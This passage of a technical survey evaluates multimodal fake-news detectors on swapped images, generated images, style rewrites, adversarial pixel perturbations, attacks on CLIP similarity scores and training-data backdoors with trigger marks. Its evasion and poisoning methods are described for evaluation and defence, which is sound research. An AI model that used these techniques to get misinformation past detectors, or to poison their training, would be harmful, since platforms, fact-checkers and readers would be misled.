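MLP-CLIP, which had the best score on the original test set, flagged only 40 of the 100 posts with an image from another event, and BERT-ResNet flagged 25. Even these counts overstate how well the detectors caught the swap, because MLP-CLIP had already flagged 27 of the posts before any change and BERT-ResNet had flagged 28. The swap therefore raised MLP-CLIP's count by 13 and lowered BERT-ResNet's by three. A harmless swap within the same event also raised MLP-CLIP's count by four, so perhaps only nine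 of the 13 extra flags are due to the wrong event.

SpotFake flagged 37 posts when they were unaltered but only 18 when their images were swapped for other pictures of the same event, although the swap did not affect whether the posts were true. At least 19 of its verdicts therefore depended on which photograph the post contained.

Changing the event's name had a larger effect on MLP-CLIP, which flagged 51 posts instead of 27. The increase may be due to the mismatch between the new text and the picture. It may also be due to the names themselves, because they came from the same dataset, where some events have mostly fake posts. The experiment can't separate these explanations. BERT-ResNet and SpotFake flagged the same number of posts as before.

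In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested five detectors by swapping images or texts between real and fake posts about the same event. The detectors encode images with VGG19, an older network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 6.44 percent when fake posts were given the images of real posts, but exchanging the texts instead had little effect. The researchers conclude that the detectors rely mainly on the image, especially for fake posts.

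That conclusion is probably right for their data, but the 6.44 percent figure may overstate the problem. Their neighbouring experiments used the Twitter (MediaEval) dataset, in which many posts are fake because the picture was doctored. If this experiment did too, replacing doctored pictures with genuine ones would have removed the falsehood from some posts, and it would be reasonable to label those posts "real".

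### Training on altered posts

One remedy is to show the detector altered posts during training. For the additional training described earlier, Tahmasebi and colleagues made two kinds of fake from captioned news photographs. In one, the caption has a photograph from elsewhere in the collection. In the other, a program replaced each name in the caption with another of the same type, for example one city with another. They trained MLP-CLIP with either kind or both, and also let the three resulting detectors vote. The first three columns of numbers again count the posts called fake out of 100:

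| Additional training data | Unaltered | Image from another event | Name of another event | Accuracy on original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 40 | 51 | 0.93 |
| Swapped images | 3 | 90 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Replaced names | 6 | 20 | 75 | 0.70 |
| Both | 21 | 100 | 61 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote of the three | 6 | 100 | 62 | 0.70 |

Training on swapped images raised the number of posts with swapped images detected from 40 to 90, but lowered the number with replaced names detected from 51 to 24. Training on replaced names had the opposite effect. The detectors evidently learned to recognise a particular alteration rather than mismatches between text and image in general. Training on both kinds, or combining detectors by vote, caught every swapped image and about three fifths of the replaced names.

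Accuracy on the original test set, however, drops from 0.93 to 0.70, which means about 440 additional errors on 1,932 posts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common swaps are. Suppose a share q of all posts are swaps like these and the rest resemble the original test set. The detector without additional training classifies 0.93(1 − q) + 0.40q of the posts correctly, and the majority vote 0.70(1 − q) + 1.00q. The vote therefore makes fewer errors only if more than about 28 percent of posts are swaps.

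A platform could run both detectors and send a post to a reviewer if either flags it. This would catch all the swaps and still catch the other fakes that the original detector catches, but it would also wrongly flag between 27 and 33 of the 100 unaltered posts.

The perfect score also applies only to an easy kind of swap. The replacement images were random pictures of other events, which CLIP is good at rejecting. Someone who wants to mislead readers about a collapsed bridge will choose a photograph of a collapsed bridge. The searches used to build NewsCLIPpings imitate this choice, and detectors do much worse on those pairs.

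Besides the difference between news captions and tweets, accuracy on the original test probably fell because "fake" means something different in the added data, where every fake is a mismatched image and text. Many fake tweets have a doctored or miscaptioned picture that fits the text well, so a detector that has learned to look for mismatches will tend to accept them.

### Six kinds of post in Weibo26

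Generated images pose a different problem, because a program can make a picture to fit any text. Older datasets contain few such pictures. Shen and colleagues built Weibo26 to cover them, using posts from 2024 to 2026. It has six kinds of post:

| Text | Image | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Real | Tennis player Zheng Qinwen faces a Russian opponent for a place in the final |
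| Original | Original | Fake | Sweeteners raise blood sugar, so people with diabetes cannot have them |
| Generated | Original | Real | A green taxi with a Sichuan licence plate appears outside a Beijing landmark |
| Generated | Original | Fake | A director at a UN climate summit urgently contacts headquarters |
| Original | Generated | Real | Students work part-time as climbing companions on Mount Tai |
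| Original | Generated | Fake | A truck fire in the city of Linhai kills two people |

Two language models wrote the generated texts from photographs in real news stories. They had to preserve the story's facts for the real posts and change something important for the fake ones, such as the place, the time, a quantity or the outcome. Six image generators produced pictures to match either true or false stories. Three reviewers checked each result and had to agree before it entered the dataset. Shen and colleagues left out any post they had used as the source for a generated one, so a detector never receives both versions.

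Weibo26 has 15,154 posts, of which 9,473 are real and 5,681 are fake. Generated text or images appear in 9,571 of the posts (63 percent). No post has both, so the dataset can't be used to test detectors on completely generated posts, which are just as easy to make.

Shen and colleagues trained nine detectors on the real and fake labels, without telling them which parts were generated. Results for six of them were:

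| Detector | Recall, fake | Recall, real | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 0.688 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| CAFE | 0.726 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| HMCAN | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| MIMoE-FND | 0.798 | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| DAMMFND | 0.812 | 0.916 | 0.924 |
| GAHR | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.959 |

GAHR misses 8.6 percent of the fake posts, while the other eight detectors miss at least 18 percent. But it wrongly flags 9.3 percent of real posts as fake, compared with 5.9 percent for MIMoE-FND. GAHR also leads on AUC, by a smaller but still clear margin.

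GAHR can also train on a second task, predicting whether the text and the image are generated. Adding this task raised accuracy on all six kinds of post, most on the three fake ones. Shen and colleagues write that these labels provide information "related to sample construction". The gains therefore call for caution, because a detector could improve on Weibo26 by learning how its makers assembled the posts, which would be useless on a real platform.

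### Generated and false are separate labels

Each post in Weibo26 has one label for whether it is true and others for whether its text or image is generated. Both kinds are necessary because a program that equated "generated" with "fake" would misclassify some posts. It would label the Mount Tai post fake because its picture is generated, but students really do offer their services as climbing companions. It would also label the false claim about sweeteners true, because no part of it is generated.

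GAHR's results also show that recognising a generated image reveals very little about whether the post is true. A version that receives only the image recognises generated images with 99.4 percent accuracy. But as the ablation above showed, without the text GAHR judges whether a post is true hardly better than a program that calls every post real.

*Fact or Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, therefore argues for checking the claim that image and text make together. Whether the image was generated still matters when it is presented as a record of something that happened, because a generated image cannot be one. The study mentions such a case, in which people share generated images as supposed evidence of troop movements in particular cities. In the Mount Tai post, the picture is only an illustration.

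GAHR's errors show how hard it is to catch a generated picture that fits a false story. It correctly rejected the truck fire in Linhai but accepted the false story about the Zibo museum described earlier, whose picture showed suitable display cases. GAHR also made the opposite error, calling a true report about stolen public taps in Japan fake after giving high weight to words such as "thefts" and "brass". Shen and colleagues attribute this error to the pair being "grounded in a false narrative", which can't be right for a post labelled real. They probably repeated the explanation for the museum by mistake.

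Recognising generated content is less reliable than the 99.4 percent result for images suggests. For text, GAHR reached 82.1 percent. Judging by the published recalls, about a third of the texts are generated, so labelling every text human-written would already give about 66 percent. The image result is probably higher because the same six generators were used in the training and test posts. Among the older image detectors, the best, NPR, scored 94.4 percent, and one based on image frequencies scored 83.3 percent.

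Detectors often score highly on clean images. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), a frozen CLIP encoder with a single trainable layer on top separates real from generated images with an AUC of about 0.99. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 20,000 text-heavy images in 28 languages, such as screenshots, documents and news pages. None of the 14 specialised detectors and three leading vision-language models tested exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Dense lettering interfered with detectors that look for fine pixel traces, and generators that draw letters well left fewer traces. Routine changes to the image pushed detectors' performance towards chance. Fake screenshots are a common form of misinformation, so this weakness matters more for news than high scores on photographs of people and landscapes.

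### Edits missing from the training data

New editing tools appear faster than researchers can collect and label examples of their output, so a detector has to deal with edits it has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested BDANN on a simple edit, turning pictures of people in fake posts into cartoons. BDANN recognised only 36.3 percent of these posts as fake. The conversion also shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, so lost detail may explain part of the failure.

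Two detectors from 2026 are designed to learn something more general than the traces of particular edits, and both use vision-language models instead of a CLIP similarity score. *CORE* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that every manipulated post contains a conflict, either between its parts or with known facts. Its example is the headline "Donald Trump wins the football award", in which a football award is an implausible prize for a president.

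They found that small vision-language models know the relevant facts but do not keep the concepts apart. A simple classifier working on one model's features could tell concepts related to the US presidency from concepts related to football awards only 61 percent of the time. CORE therefore trains on 14,000 fake posts for which larger models have named the two conflicting things and where each comes from. If z₁ and z₂ are the vectors for the two things, one part of the loss is

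L = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s · cos(z₁, z₂) + b))),

where s and b are learned numbers. With s = 5 and b = 0, a cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.98, and a cosine of −0.8 gives 0.02. Training thus pushes the two vectors apart. CORE also learns to write down the conflict as the reason for its verdict. Without the loss above, its accuracy on four datasets fell by an average of almost 12 points.

In the strictest test, Shen, Wang and colleagues trained each detector on 3,000 examples from three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth. Besides NewsCLIPpings, they used DGM⁴, which has random edits to pictures and captions, MDSM, in which a generated text supports the edited picture, and MMFakeBench, which mixes 12 kinds of misinformation. The accuracies in percent were:

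| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | DGM⁴ | MMFakeBench | MDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 40.2 | 42.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| FKA-Owl | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| HAMMER | 50.3 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| CORE | 60.3 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

CORE is about 8 to 17 points ahead of the next best detector, but its scores are still low. On NewsCLIPpings, random guessing scores 50 percent, and MUSE, after training on that dataset, scored 80.7 percent using only the cosine similarity between image and caption. On MMFakeBench, about 70 percent of the posts are fake, so labeling every post fake would score higher than CORE.

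A few labelled examples help a good deal. After training on 100 posts from the target dataset, CORE reached 64.3 percent on NewsCLIPpings, 59.7 on DGM⁴, 73.5 on MMFakeBench and 69.0 on MDSM. This suggests that when a new kind of manipulation appears, fact-checkers could label the first hundred cases and developers could use them to update the detector.

Shen, Wang and colleagues also collected 100 recent fake posts, mostly about events in 2025. CORE recognised 74 of them, while three older detectors each recognised between 44 and 52. Because all 100 posts are fake, the test doesn't measure how often the detectors flag real posts as fake.

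The same study helps explain why CLIP alone cannot find conflicts with known facts. On 200 multiple-choice questions about politics, culture, history and science, CLIP and a similar network averaged 41 percent, while two small vision-language models averaged 96 percent. The format disadvantaged CLIP, which had to choose the answer whose vector was closest to the question's. But FND-CLIP's similarity score also measures how close vectors are, and a question about who holds an office may be equally close to the names of several politicians.

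*Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains its detector, REFORM, to explain its verdicts. REFORM first learns to write reasons supplied by a larger model, then learns reasons and verdicts together. In the final stage, it generates several answers for each case, and an answer earns a higher reward if the verdict is right, the reason agrees with it and the marked region matches the edited part of the picture.

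REFORM was trained on posts based on The New York Times and tested on four other news outlets. The kinds of manipulation were the same, including swapped faces, new backgrounds, completely generated scenes and invented text. REFORM's accuracy was 96.7 percent on The New York Times and averaged 86.1 percent on the other four outlets, compared with 83.9 percent for AMD and 70.1 percent for HAMMER. When the training posts came from The Guardian, REFORM's average on the other outlets was 78.4 percent. A change of outlet alone can therefore lower accuracy by between 10 and 16 percentage points.

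To test REFORM on unfamiliar manipulations, Wang and colleagues ran it on MMFakeBench without further training. They report an F1 of 74.9 on the 1,000 validation posts, against at most 51.8 for the other models. These scores aren't directly comparable, because REFORM's is the F1 for fake posts alone, while the others are averages over both classes. A program that called every post fake would have an F1 of 82 for fake posts.

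Based on the published precision and recall, REFORM caught about 528 of the 700 fake posts but also flagged about 181 of the 300 real ones. Averaging F1 over both classes gives a fairer comparison, and REFORM scores about 58. It still outperforms the other models, some of which are over 30 times as large, but a detector that flags 60 percent of real posts is not usable on new kinds of manipulation.

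### Changes too small to see

Someone with a copy of a detector's image network can use it to calculate small pixel changes that push the verdict in the wrong direction. These changes, called adversarial perturbations, can be enough to get a fake post past the detector. They are much more effective than random noise of the same strength.

Chen and colleagues tested this on their five detectors with the Twitter and Weibo datasets. When they paired 1,000 altered images with the original texts, the accuracy of all five detectors fell from over 70 percent on unaltered posts to about 30 percent. That is worse than guessing, because the changes steer the detectors to the wrong answer. Pairing altered texts with the original images lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

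The changes had strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the strongest corresponds to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which people might well notice in a smooth area such as sky. The weakest corresponds to fewer than three steps, which hardly anyone would see. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy was almost the same at all three strengths.

Att-RNN, the oldest of the five detectors, was slightly less accurate on unaltered posts than the best detector but lost less accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism, which relates the image to the text. This is only a plausible guess, because they tested just five detectors, which differ in many ways.

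Chen and colleagues restored much of the accuracy by shrinking the altered images from about 400 × 600 pixels to 224 × 224, which raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so if an attacker has made one pixel two steps brighter and the one beside it two steps darker, their average is unchanged.

This defence works only if the attacker has not planned for it. FND-CLIP always resizes images to 224 × 224, so an attacker who knows this can calculate changes that survive resizing. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* tests generated-image detectors against changes designed to survive resizing, compression and screenshots.

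Chen and colleagues also examined backdoors, in which someone with access to the training process adds a small mark to some training posts and gives them the wrong label. The detector then misjudges later posts with the same mark. Larger marks and more marked posts did more damage, and the damage was greatest when the marks were on pictures of much-discussed events. When a tenth of the training posts were marked, filtering out posts that produced unusual patterns inside the network brought accuracy back to 88.4 percent, almost the normal level.

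### Hardened CLIP encoders

Replacing VGG19 with CLIP does not remove the danger. FND-CLIP uses public CLIP weights and keeps them frozen, so an attacker can copy that part of the detector exactly. Most evidence on how CLIP responds to altered images comes from other tasks. In Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, altered images reduced the performance of vision-language models with a standard CLIP encoder to near zero at describing pictures and answering questions about them. The strongest alterations changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps.

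Attackers can also target the similarity score. In one test, *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised CLIP's similarity scores between images and chosen texts by an average of 27 percent, while the images kept much of their visual quality. In the worked example of FND-CLIP above, raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.30 changed the verdict from fake to real. *FoCLIP* also offers a defence based on converting images to greyscale, which sharply lowers the scores of manipulated ones. A check for this drop recognised manipulated images with 91 percent accuracy.

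A more general defence is adversarial training, which hardens an encoder by training it on altered images. At each step, the program looks for the small change δ that does the most damage and then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage:

minimise over the weights: the largest loss(x + δ) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where x is the image, δᵢ is the change to one colour value and ε is the limit on its size. The encoder learns to give nearly the same vector to an image and its altered copies.

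*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested hardened CLIP encoders on ImageNet and 13 other classification datasets. The encoders were harder to fool with altered images but less accurate on unaltered ones. In a news detector, this loss of accuracy would affect every post, while only a few posts may contain an attack.

Earlier methods kept the hardened encoder's vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so that developers could swap one encoder for the other. Malik and colleagues found that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead used encoders hardened on very large collections of images and texts, and trained the rest of the system to work with them. Under strong attacks, these systems answered questions with 11.7 percent higher accuracy on average than systems with the interchangeable encoders. Hardening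 the encoder first was important, because adversarial training of a complete system that still had the ordinary CLIP encoder made it worse on both altered and unaltered images.

They also tested a defence that needs no training, which applies strong random transformations to each image before it reaches the encoder. The transformations break up the calculated pattern much as resizing does. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on unaltered images. As with resizing, the test assumed that the attacker did not know about the transformations.

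FND-CLIP could adopt an exchangeable encoder fairly easily, because the encoder's image vectors would still be comparable with CLIP's text vectors, which the cosine similarity requires. Developers would have to recompute the running mean and deviation of the similarity scores and retrain the projection heads. One of the more robust encoders would first need an extra layer to map its vectors into CLIP's space. In either case, developers would also need to harden the detector's ResNet, because it supplies 2,048 of the 2,560 numbers in the image feature and an attacker could target it instead.

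## Testing on reworded text

Someone who wants to get a false post past a detector can also change its text. The smallest edits change single characters, such as replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. Larger edits replace a few words, and a language model can rewrite the whole post in a different tone while keeping the claim. For example, the false headline "SHOCKING: cannabis oil WIPES OUT cancer and doctors are hiding it" could become "Cannabis oil cures cancer, a fact that doctors have withheld".

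A complete rewrite is the most serious of these for a detector that relies on text. The evidence against a false claim is usually outside the post, so BERT and the layers after it learn features that are more common in the text of fake posts, such as capital letters, alarmist language and insults. Misspelling a word leaves most of these features in place, but a rewrite can remove them all without making the claim any less false. FND-CLIP is vulnerable to rewriting because its text branch alone is nearly as accurate as the full detector.

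### News in another publisher's style

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, measured how much text-only detectors depend on style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the fake articles in their test sets in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. A detector that associates sober prose with truth should then misclassify articles of both kinds.

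They tested 13 detectors on Politifact, GossipCop and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Each set has equal numbers of real and fake articles. The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over both classes, before and after rewriting. It also includes SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues developed in response.

| Detector | Politifact | GossipCop | LUN |
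|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| SAFE, text part only | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5, no training | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, no training | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

LLaMA2-13B has the largest loss, 38 points on LUN. BERT loses 5.5 to 24.6 points. On LUN, BERT and RoBERTa end up close to the 50 percent that guessing would give.

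The test rewrites real news as well as fake news, so these losses do not measure how easily a liar could escape detection. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 85 of 100 real articles and 85 of 100 fake ones. If it catches only 70 of the fakes after they are rewritten, its accuracy falls from 85 to 77.5 percent. If it also accepts only 60 of the real articles after they are rewritten as tabloid stories, its accuracy falls to 65 percent. Real articles then account for 12.5 of the 20 points lost, though nobody spreading fake news would have reason to rewrite them.

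The results suggest that real articles contribute a lot. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with The New York Times in place of CNN and The Sun in place of the National Enquirer. For RoBERTa on LUN, F1 changed by about one point when the fakes imitated a different newspaper, and by 16 points when the real articles imitated a different tabloid.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found a related asymmetry in three language models with no training on the task. Sensational and emotional rewrites reduced accuracy to between 58 and 83 percent of its original value, while objective and neutral ones did little damage, possibly because sensational rewrites make every article resemble a fake. Neutral rewrites may still help fakes evade detection. Overall accuracy can stay the same if a detector accepts more real articles but also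 misses more fakes, and the study doesn't report errors for each class.

The models' confidence also stayed high when their accuracy fell. On LUN, the most damaging combination of styles reduced LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 86.9 to 37.1 percent, but its confidence stayed near 95 percent. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to reviewers would have missed most of these errors.

### Training a detector to ignore style

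SheepDog is a RoBERTa detector that trains on every article in three versions: the original, a rewrite in an objective or neutral tone, and a rewrite in an emotional or sensational one. Its loss is

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr,

where L_news is the usual cross-entropy on the original. The style loss L_style penalises the network when a rewrite gets a different probability from the original. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original's prediction and those for the two rewrites.

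For example, suppose the network gives a fake article a 0.9 probability of being fake, its neutral rewrite 0.3 and its sensational rewrite 0.8. The divergence from the original is 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.7) = 0.79 for the neutral rewrite and 0.04 for the sensational one, so L_style is 0.42. Training mainly moves the neutral rewrite's probability towards the original's.

The last term, L_attr, trains the network to predict what is wrong with a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources, using labels from GPT-3.5. It contributes little. On the rewritten LUN articles, F1 falls from 85.6 to 84.8 without L_attr, but to 53.3 without the rewrites and the style loss, almost the level of plain RoBERTa.

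SheepDog also improves F1 on the unaltered LUN articles, scoring 93.0 compared with 82.1 for RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues say this is partly because the training data contains no articles from the test outlets, so a detector cannot benefit from learning an outlet's style. But they also describe their LUN split as random, which would normally put articles from the same outlets in both the training and test sets.

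A detector that ignores style does not necessarily check facts. SheepDog has no access to outside evidence, so it may still rely on event-specific names and topics.

### Searching for harder rewrites

A detector trained on a few fixed tones may learn only to recognise those tones. To address this, *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdStyle, which searches for new styles during training. In each of ten rounds, a language model receives earlier style instructions and a measure of how much each one confused the detector, then proposes 30 more. The program tests these on a small sample of articles. It picks three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, and adds the resulting rewrites to the training data.

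The measure of confusion is |AUC − 0.5|, where a lower value means more confusion. For example, an AUC of 0.55 gives 0.05, and an AUC of 0.90 gives 0.40. The program avoids styles that push the AUC far below 0.5, because a rewrite that reverses the detector's verdicts may have changed the content.

Park and colleagues tested AdStyle on Politifact, GossipCop and Constraint, a collection of social media posts about COVID-19. They appear to have rewritten the whole test set in the style of one publisher at a time, so real and fake texts received the same treatment. The table shows the average AUC over four publishers:

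| Training | Test texts | Politifact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.936 | 0.865 | 0.989 |
| Ordinary | Rewritten | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| SheepDog | Rewritten | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | Rewritten | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

The ordinary detector loses 2 to 12 points of AUC. The loss is largest on Constraint, which is also the most relevant of the three datasets to image-text detectors because it consists of short posts. AdStyle's lead over SheepDog is small on GossipCop and Constraint, and largest when training data are scarce. With a tenth of the Politifact training articles, AdStyle reaches 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653.

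GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test rewrites, so the trained detectors might have learned its habits instead of learning to ignore style. To check this, Park and colleagues had Google's Gemini-Pro rewrite the Politifact test articles. The average AUC was 0.912 for AdStyle, 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for the ordinary detector, so most of the benefit does not depend on using the same model for both sets of rewrites.

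They also found that summaries written with no instruction about style lowered the ordinary detector's AUC on Politifact to 0.852, about as much as the publisher styles did. A detector may therefore do worse when text loses detail or is machine-written, even if no one tries to change the tone.

### Style, emotion and framing

*MANTIS* (2026) separates three aspects of presentation. A language model rewrites each article in the style of a mainstream newspaper or a tabloid, with neutral or strong emotion, and as public information or as a bid for attention. The model, which does not receive the label, may change only the chosen aspect and must keep names, numbers, dates, negations, sources and the degree of certainty.

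The MANTIS detector trains on the original article and on whichever of the six rewrites currently has the highest loss:

L = λ L_original + (1 − λ) L_worst.

Suppose the model gives a fake article a 0.9 probability of being fake in its original form and 0.4 in its most deceptive rewrite. The two losses are 0.11 and 0.92, and with λ = 0.75 their weighted sum is 0.31. The rewrite accounts for about three quarters of this sum, although its weight is a quarter. The most deceptive rewrite may differ between articles, so the training adapts to each one.

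The test rewords fake articles to seem more credible and real ones to seem less credible. The table gives average F1 on GossipCop in percent. The last column shows how many of the verdicts that were right on the original text became wrong under at least one of the three changes. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) introduced AdSent, a detector trained to disregard sentiment.

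| Detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing | Verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa | 74.3 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 15.7 |
| SheepDog | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 8.6 |
| AdSent | 78.3 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 12.9 |
| MANTIS | 78.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 5.1 |

BERT's F1 hardly changes, but more than a sixth of its correct verdicts become wrong under at least one rewrite. Both can be true because F1 also counts the articles that a rewrite moves from wrong to right, and because the last column combines three changes.

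Changing the style lowers BERT's score by 2 points here and 5 on Politifact, less than half the drop that Wu and colleagues measured. The stricter rules are a likely reason. Some of the drop in the earlier test may have come from changes to the content or from more extreme styles.

Zero-shot language models remain vulnerable even when they are recent. On Politifact, changes of framing lowered the F1 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 80.4 to 56.8.

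The MANTIS detector's advantage is partly due to its size, since it uses a language model with 8 billion weights, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. Fine-tuning the same large model only on original GossipCop articles reduces the share of overturned verdicts to 9.1 percent, and training on the worst rewrites lowers it to 5.1 percent. On Politifact, the share is 7.5 percent for MANTIS and 8.6 percent for AdSent, but with only 90 test articles, the difference is less than one article.

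The protection is also incomplete. MANTIS's F1 fell from 93.5 on the original Politifact articles to 82.0 on the versions reworded to imitate CNN and the National Enquirer. AdSent scored higher on the reworded versions, at 85.5.

### Did the rewrites keep the claim?

In all these tests, a rewrite keeps the label of its original, which is fair only if the claim has not changed. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from each article and judge whether the objective rewrite still supported it. They also checked whether the original supported the rewrite's central claim. GPT-3.5 found support in 86 to 89 percent of cases. Some of the other cases may be errors by GPT-3.5, but in one published example the rewrite does change the claim. The original article says that photographs show a politician's daughter smoking marijuana, and the rewrite says "allegedly smoking", which weakens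 the claim and could make a false statement defensible.

Two people checked 60 rewrites from *MANTIS* and judged that 58 preserved the facts, or 97 percent (95 percent Wilson interval, 89 to 99 percent). If each rewrite independently has a 3.3 percent chance of changing a claim, about one article in ten will have a changed claim in at least one of its three rewrites. A changed claim doesn't always change the correct verdict, but it could explain part of the 5.1 percent of verdicts that MANTIS appears to get wrong after rewriting.

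### Why small text changes did less damage

Chen and colleagues found that altering text lowered the scores of five image-text detectors by no more than 10 points. Their attacks changed characters and words, and one could alter at most 10 percent of the characters. Tone, sentence structure and most of the vocabulary survived, and readers could easily see that someone had tampered with the text. The finding is therefore weak evidence about fluent rewrites, although it seems to conflict with the losses above.

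The detectors could also use the image, which helps most where the text is a weak clue anyway, as on the Twitter dataset. The two BERT-based detectors, BDANN and SpotFake, were not very sensitive to the altered texts, while EANN and MVAE were more sensitive. Training on altered texts helped, but Chen and colleagues caution that it is difficult to defend against a kind of change that isn't known in advance.

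The ranges also overlap. BERT loses 5.5 points on GossipCop in the publisher test and less under the MANTIS rules. Complete rewrites can do much more damage than small changes, but the loss depends on how closely style and label are linked in the dataset.

### How rewording affects CLIP

FND-CLIP encodes the text with both BERT and CLIP, and rewording can affect both. It changes the tone of the text that BERT encodes and may change how well the text matches the picture in CLIP. CLIP should depend less on tone than BERT, but it can also miss changes that make a true text false.

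In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make small changes to correct captions and looked for false captions that CLIP scored higher than the originals. In one illustration, CLIP scores "a bed is sitting on a baby" higher than the correct description for a picture of a baby sitting on a bed. In another, the cosine similarity is 0.34 for the true caption and 0.37 for the false one.

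A false caption counted as a success if it scored higher with CLIP than the original caption, made a different claim and used similar wording. With one attempt per picture, an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights succeeded for 6.9 percent of the pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. After training for this task, and with four attempts per picture, it succeeded for 42.1 percent.

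Of the captions selected against CLIP, 29.4 percent also met all the criteria for fooling SigLIP, a newer image-text encoder, and 25.4 percent did for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with rearranged words. The results show that false captions with high scores are easy to find, but they do not measure how often ordinary mistakes go unnoticed. The captions were also short, and Ahn and colleagues did not test them in a fake news detector.

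Swapping roles can matter a great deal in news. Suppose a photograph shows police attacking protesters, and the caption says so. The cosine is a sum of products, so one can imagine dividing it into contributions. In this invented example, the people and the street contribute 0.200, the violence 0.095, and who is attacking whom 0.005, for a total of 0.300. If the caption instead says that protesters are attacking police, only the last contribution changes, from 0.005 to -0.005, and the cosine falls to 0.290.

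When the caption is changed to blame the victims, FND-CLIP's similarity weight drops from 0.73 to 0.69, using the running mean of 0.25 and deviation of 0.05 from the earlier example. If the text and image features are the same as in that example, the probability that the post is fake rises from 0.43 to 0.45, so FND-CLIP still classifies it as real.

BERT is more sensitive to sentence structure, so its vector will probably change more. But BERT does not process the picture, so its vector cannot show which version is true. To determine that, the detector would need a layer that compares the roles in the text with those in the image, and CLIP's vectors may not contain enough detail for this.

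A change in style could cause the opposite problem, shifting the similarity weight even though the claim stays the same. If sensational wording lowered the cosine from 0.30 to 0.25, the weight would drop from 0.73 to 0.50, a much larger drop than for the swapped roles. It is an open question whether tone has such an effect on CLIP's similarity for news posts. In FND-CLIP, automatically summarizing long texts might remove some of the tone before CLIP encodes them.

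### Posts varied by generative models

*Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests six detectors that receive text, an image and evidence from the web. Three are general vision-language models and three are systems designed to detect misinformation. The benchmark, DriftBench, has 16,000 posts. It starts with 2,000 true and 2,000 out-of-context text-image pairs from NewsCLIPpings and adds versions with reworded text, a generated variant of the image, or both. It also includes fake posts with invented stories.

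The average F1 fell by 14.8 points, but this number has little to do with wording. It equals the average loss on posts where only the image had changed. The separate results for real posts show the difference. The table gives the percentage of real posts that each detector accepted:

| Detector | Unchanged | Reworded text | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 | 74.7 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2 | 83.7 | 53.5 |
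| Qwen-VL | 91.1 | 89.2 | 62.7 |
| CMIE | 93.6 | 93.7 | 72.8 |
| SNIFFER | 93.2 | 93.4 | 76.0 |
| LEMMA | 92.8 | 92.0 | 83.1 |

Rewording lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 5.5 points and the others' by less than two. The rewording was mild, however. GPT-4o paraphrased short press captions without changing their tone. For example, volunteers who "fight to contain" a bushfire now "work to control" it. This tests paraphrasing, and the captions had little style to remove.

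The performance losses from generated images are also open to dispute. Li and colleagues label the varied posts real because three people confirmed that they kept the meaning of the originals, but it is reasonable for a detector to reject a generated picture as a record of a real bushfire.

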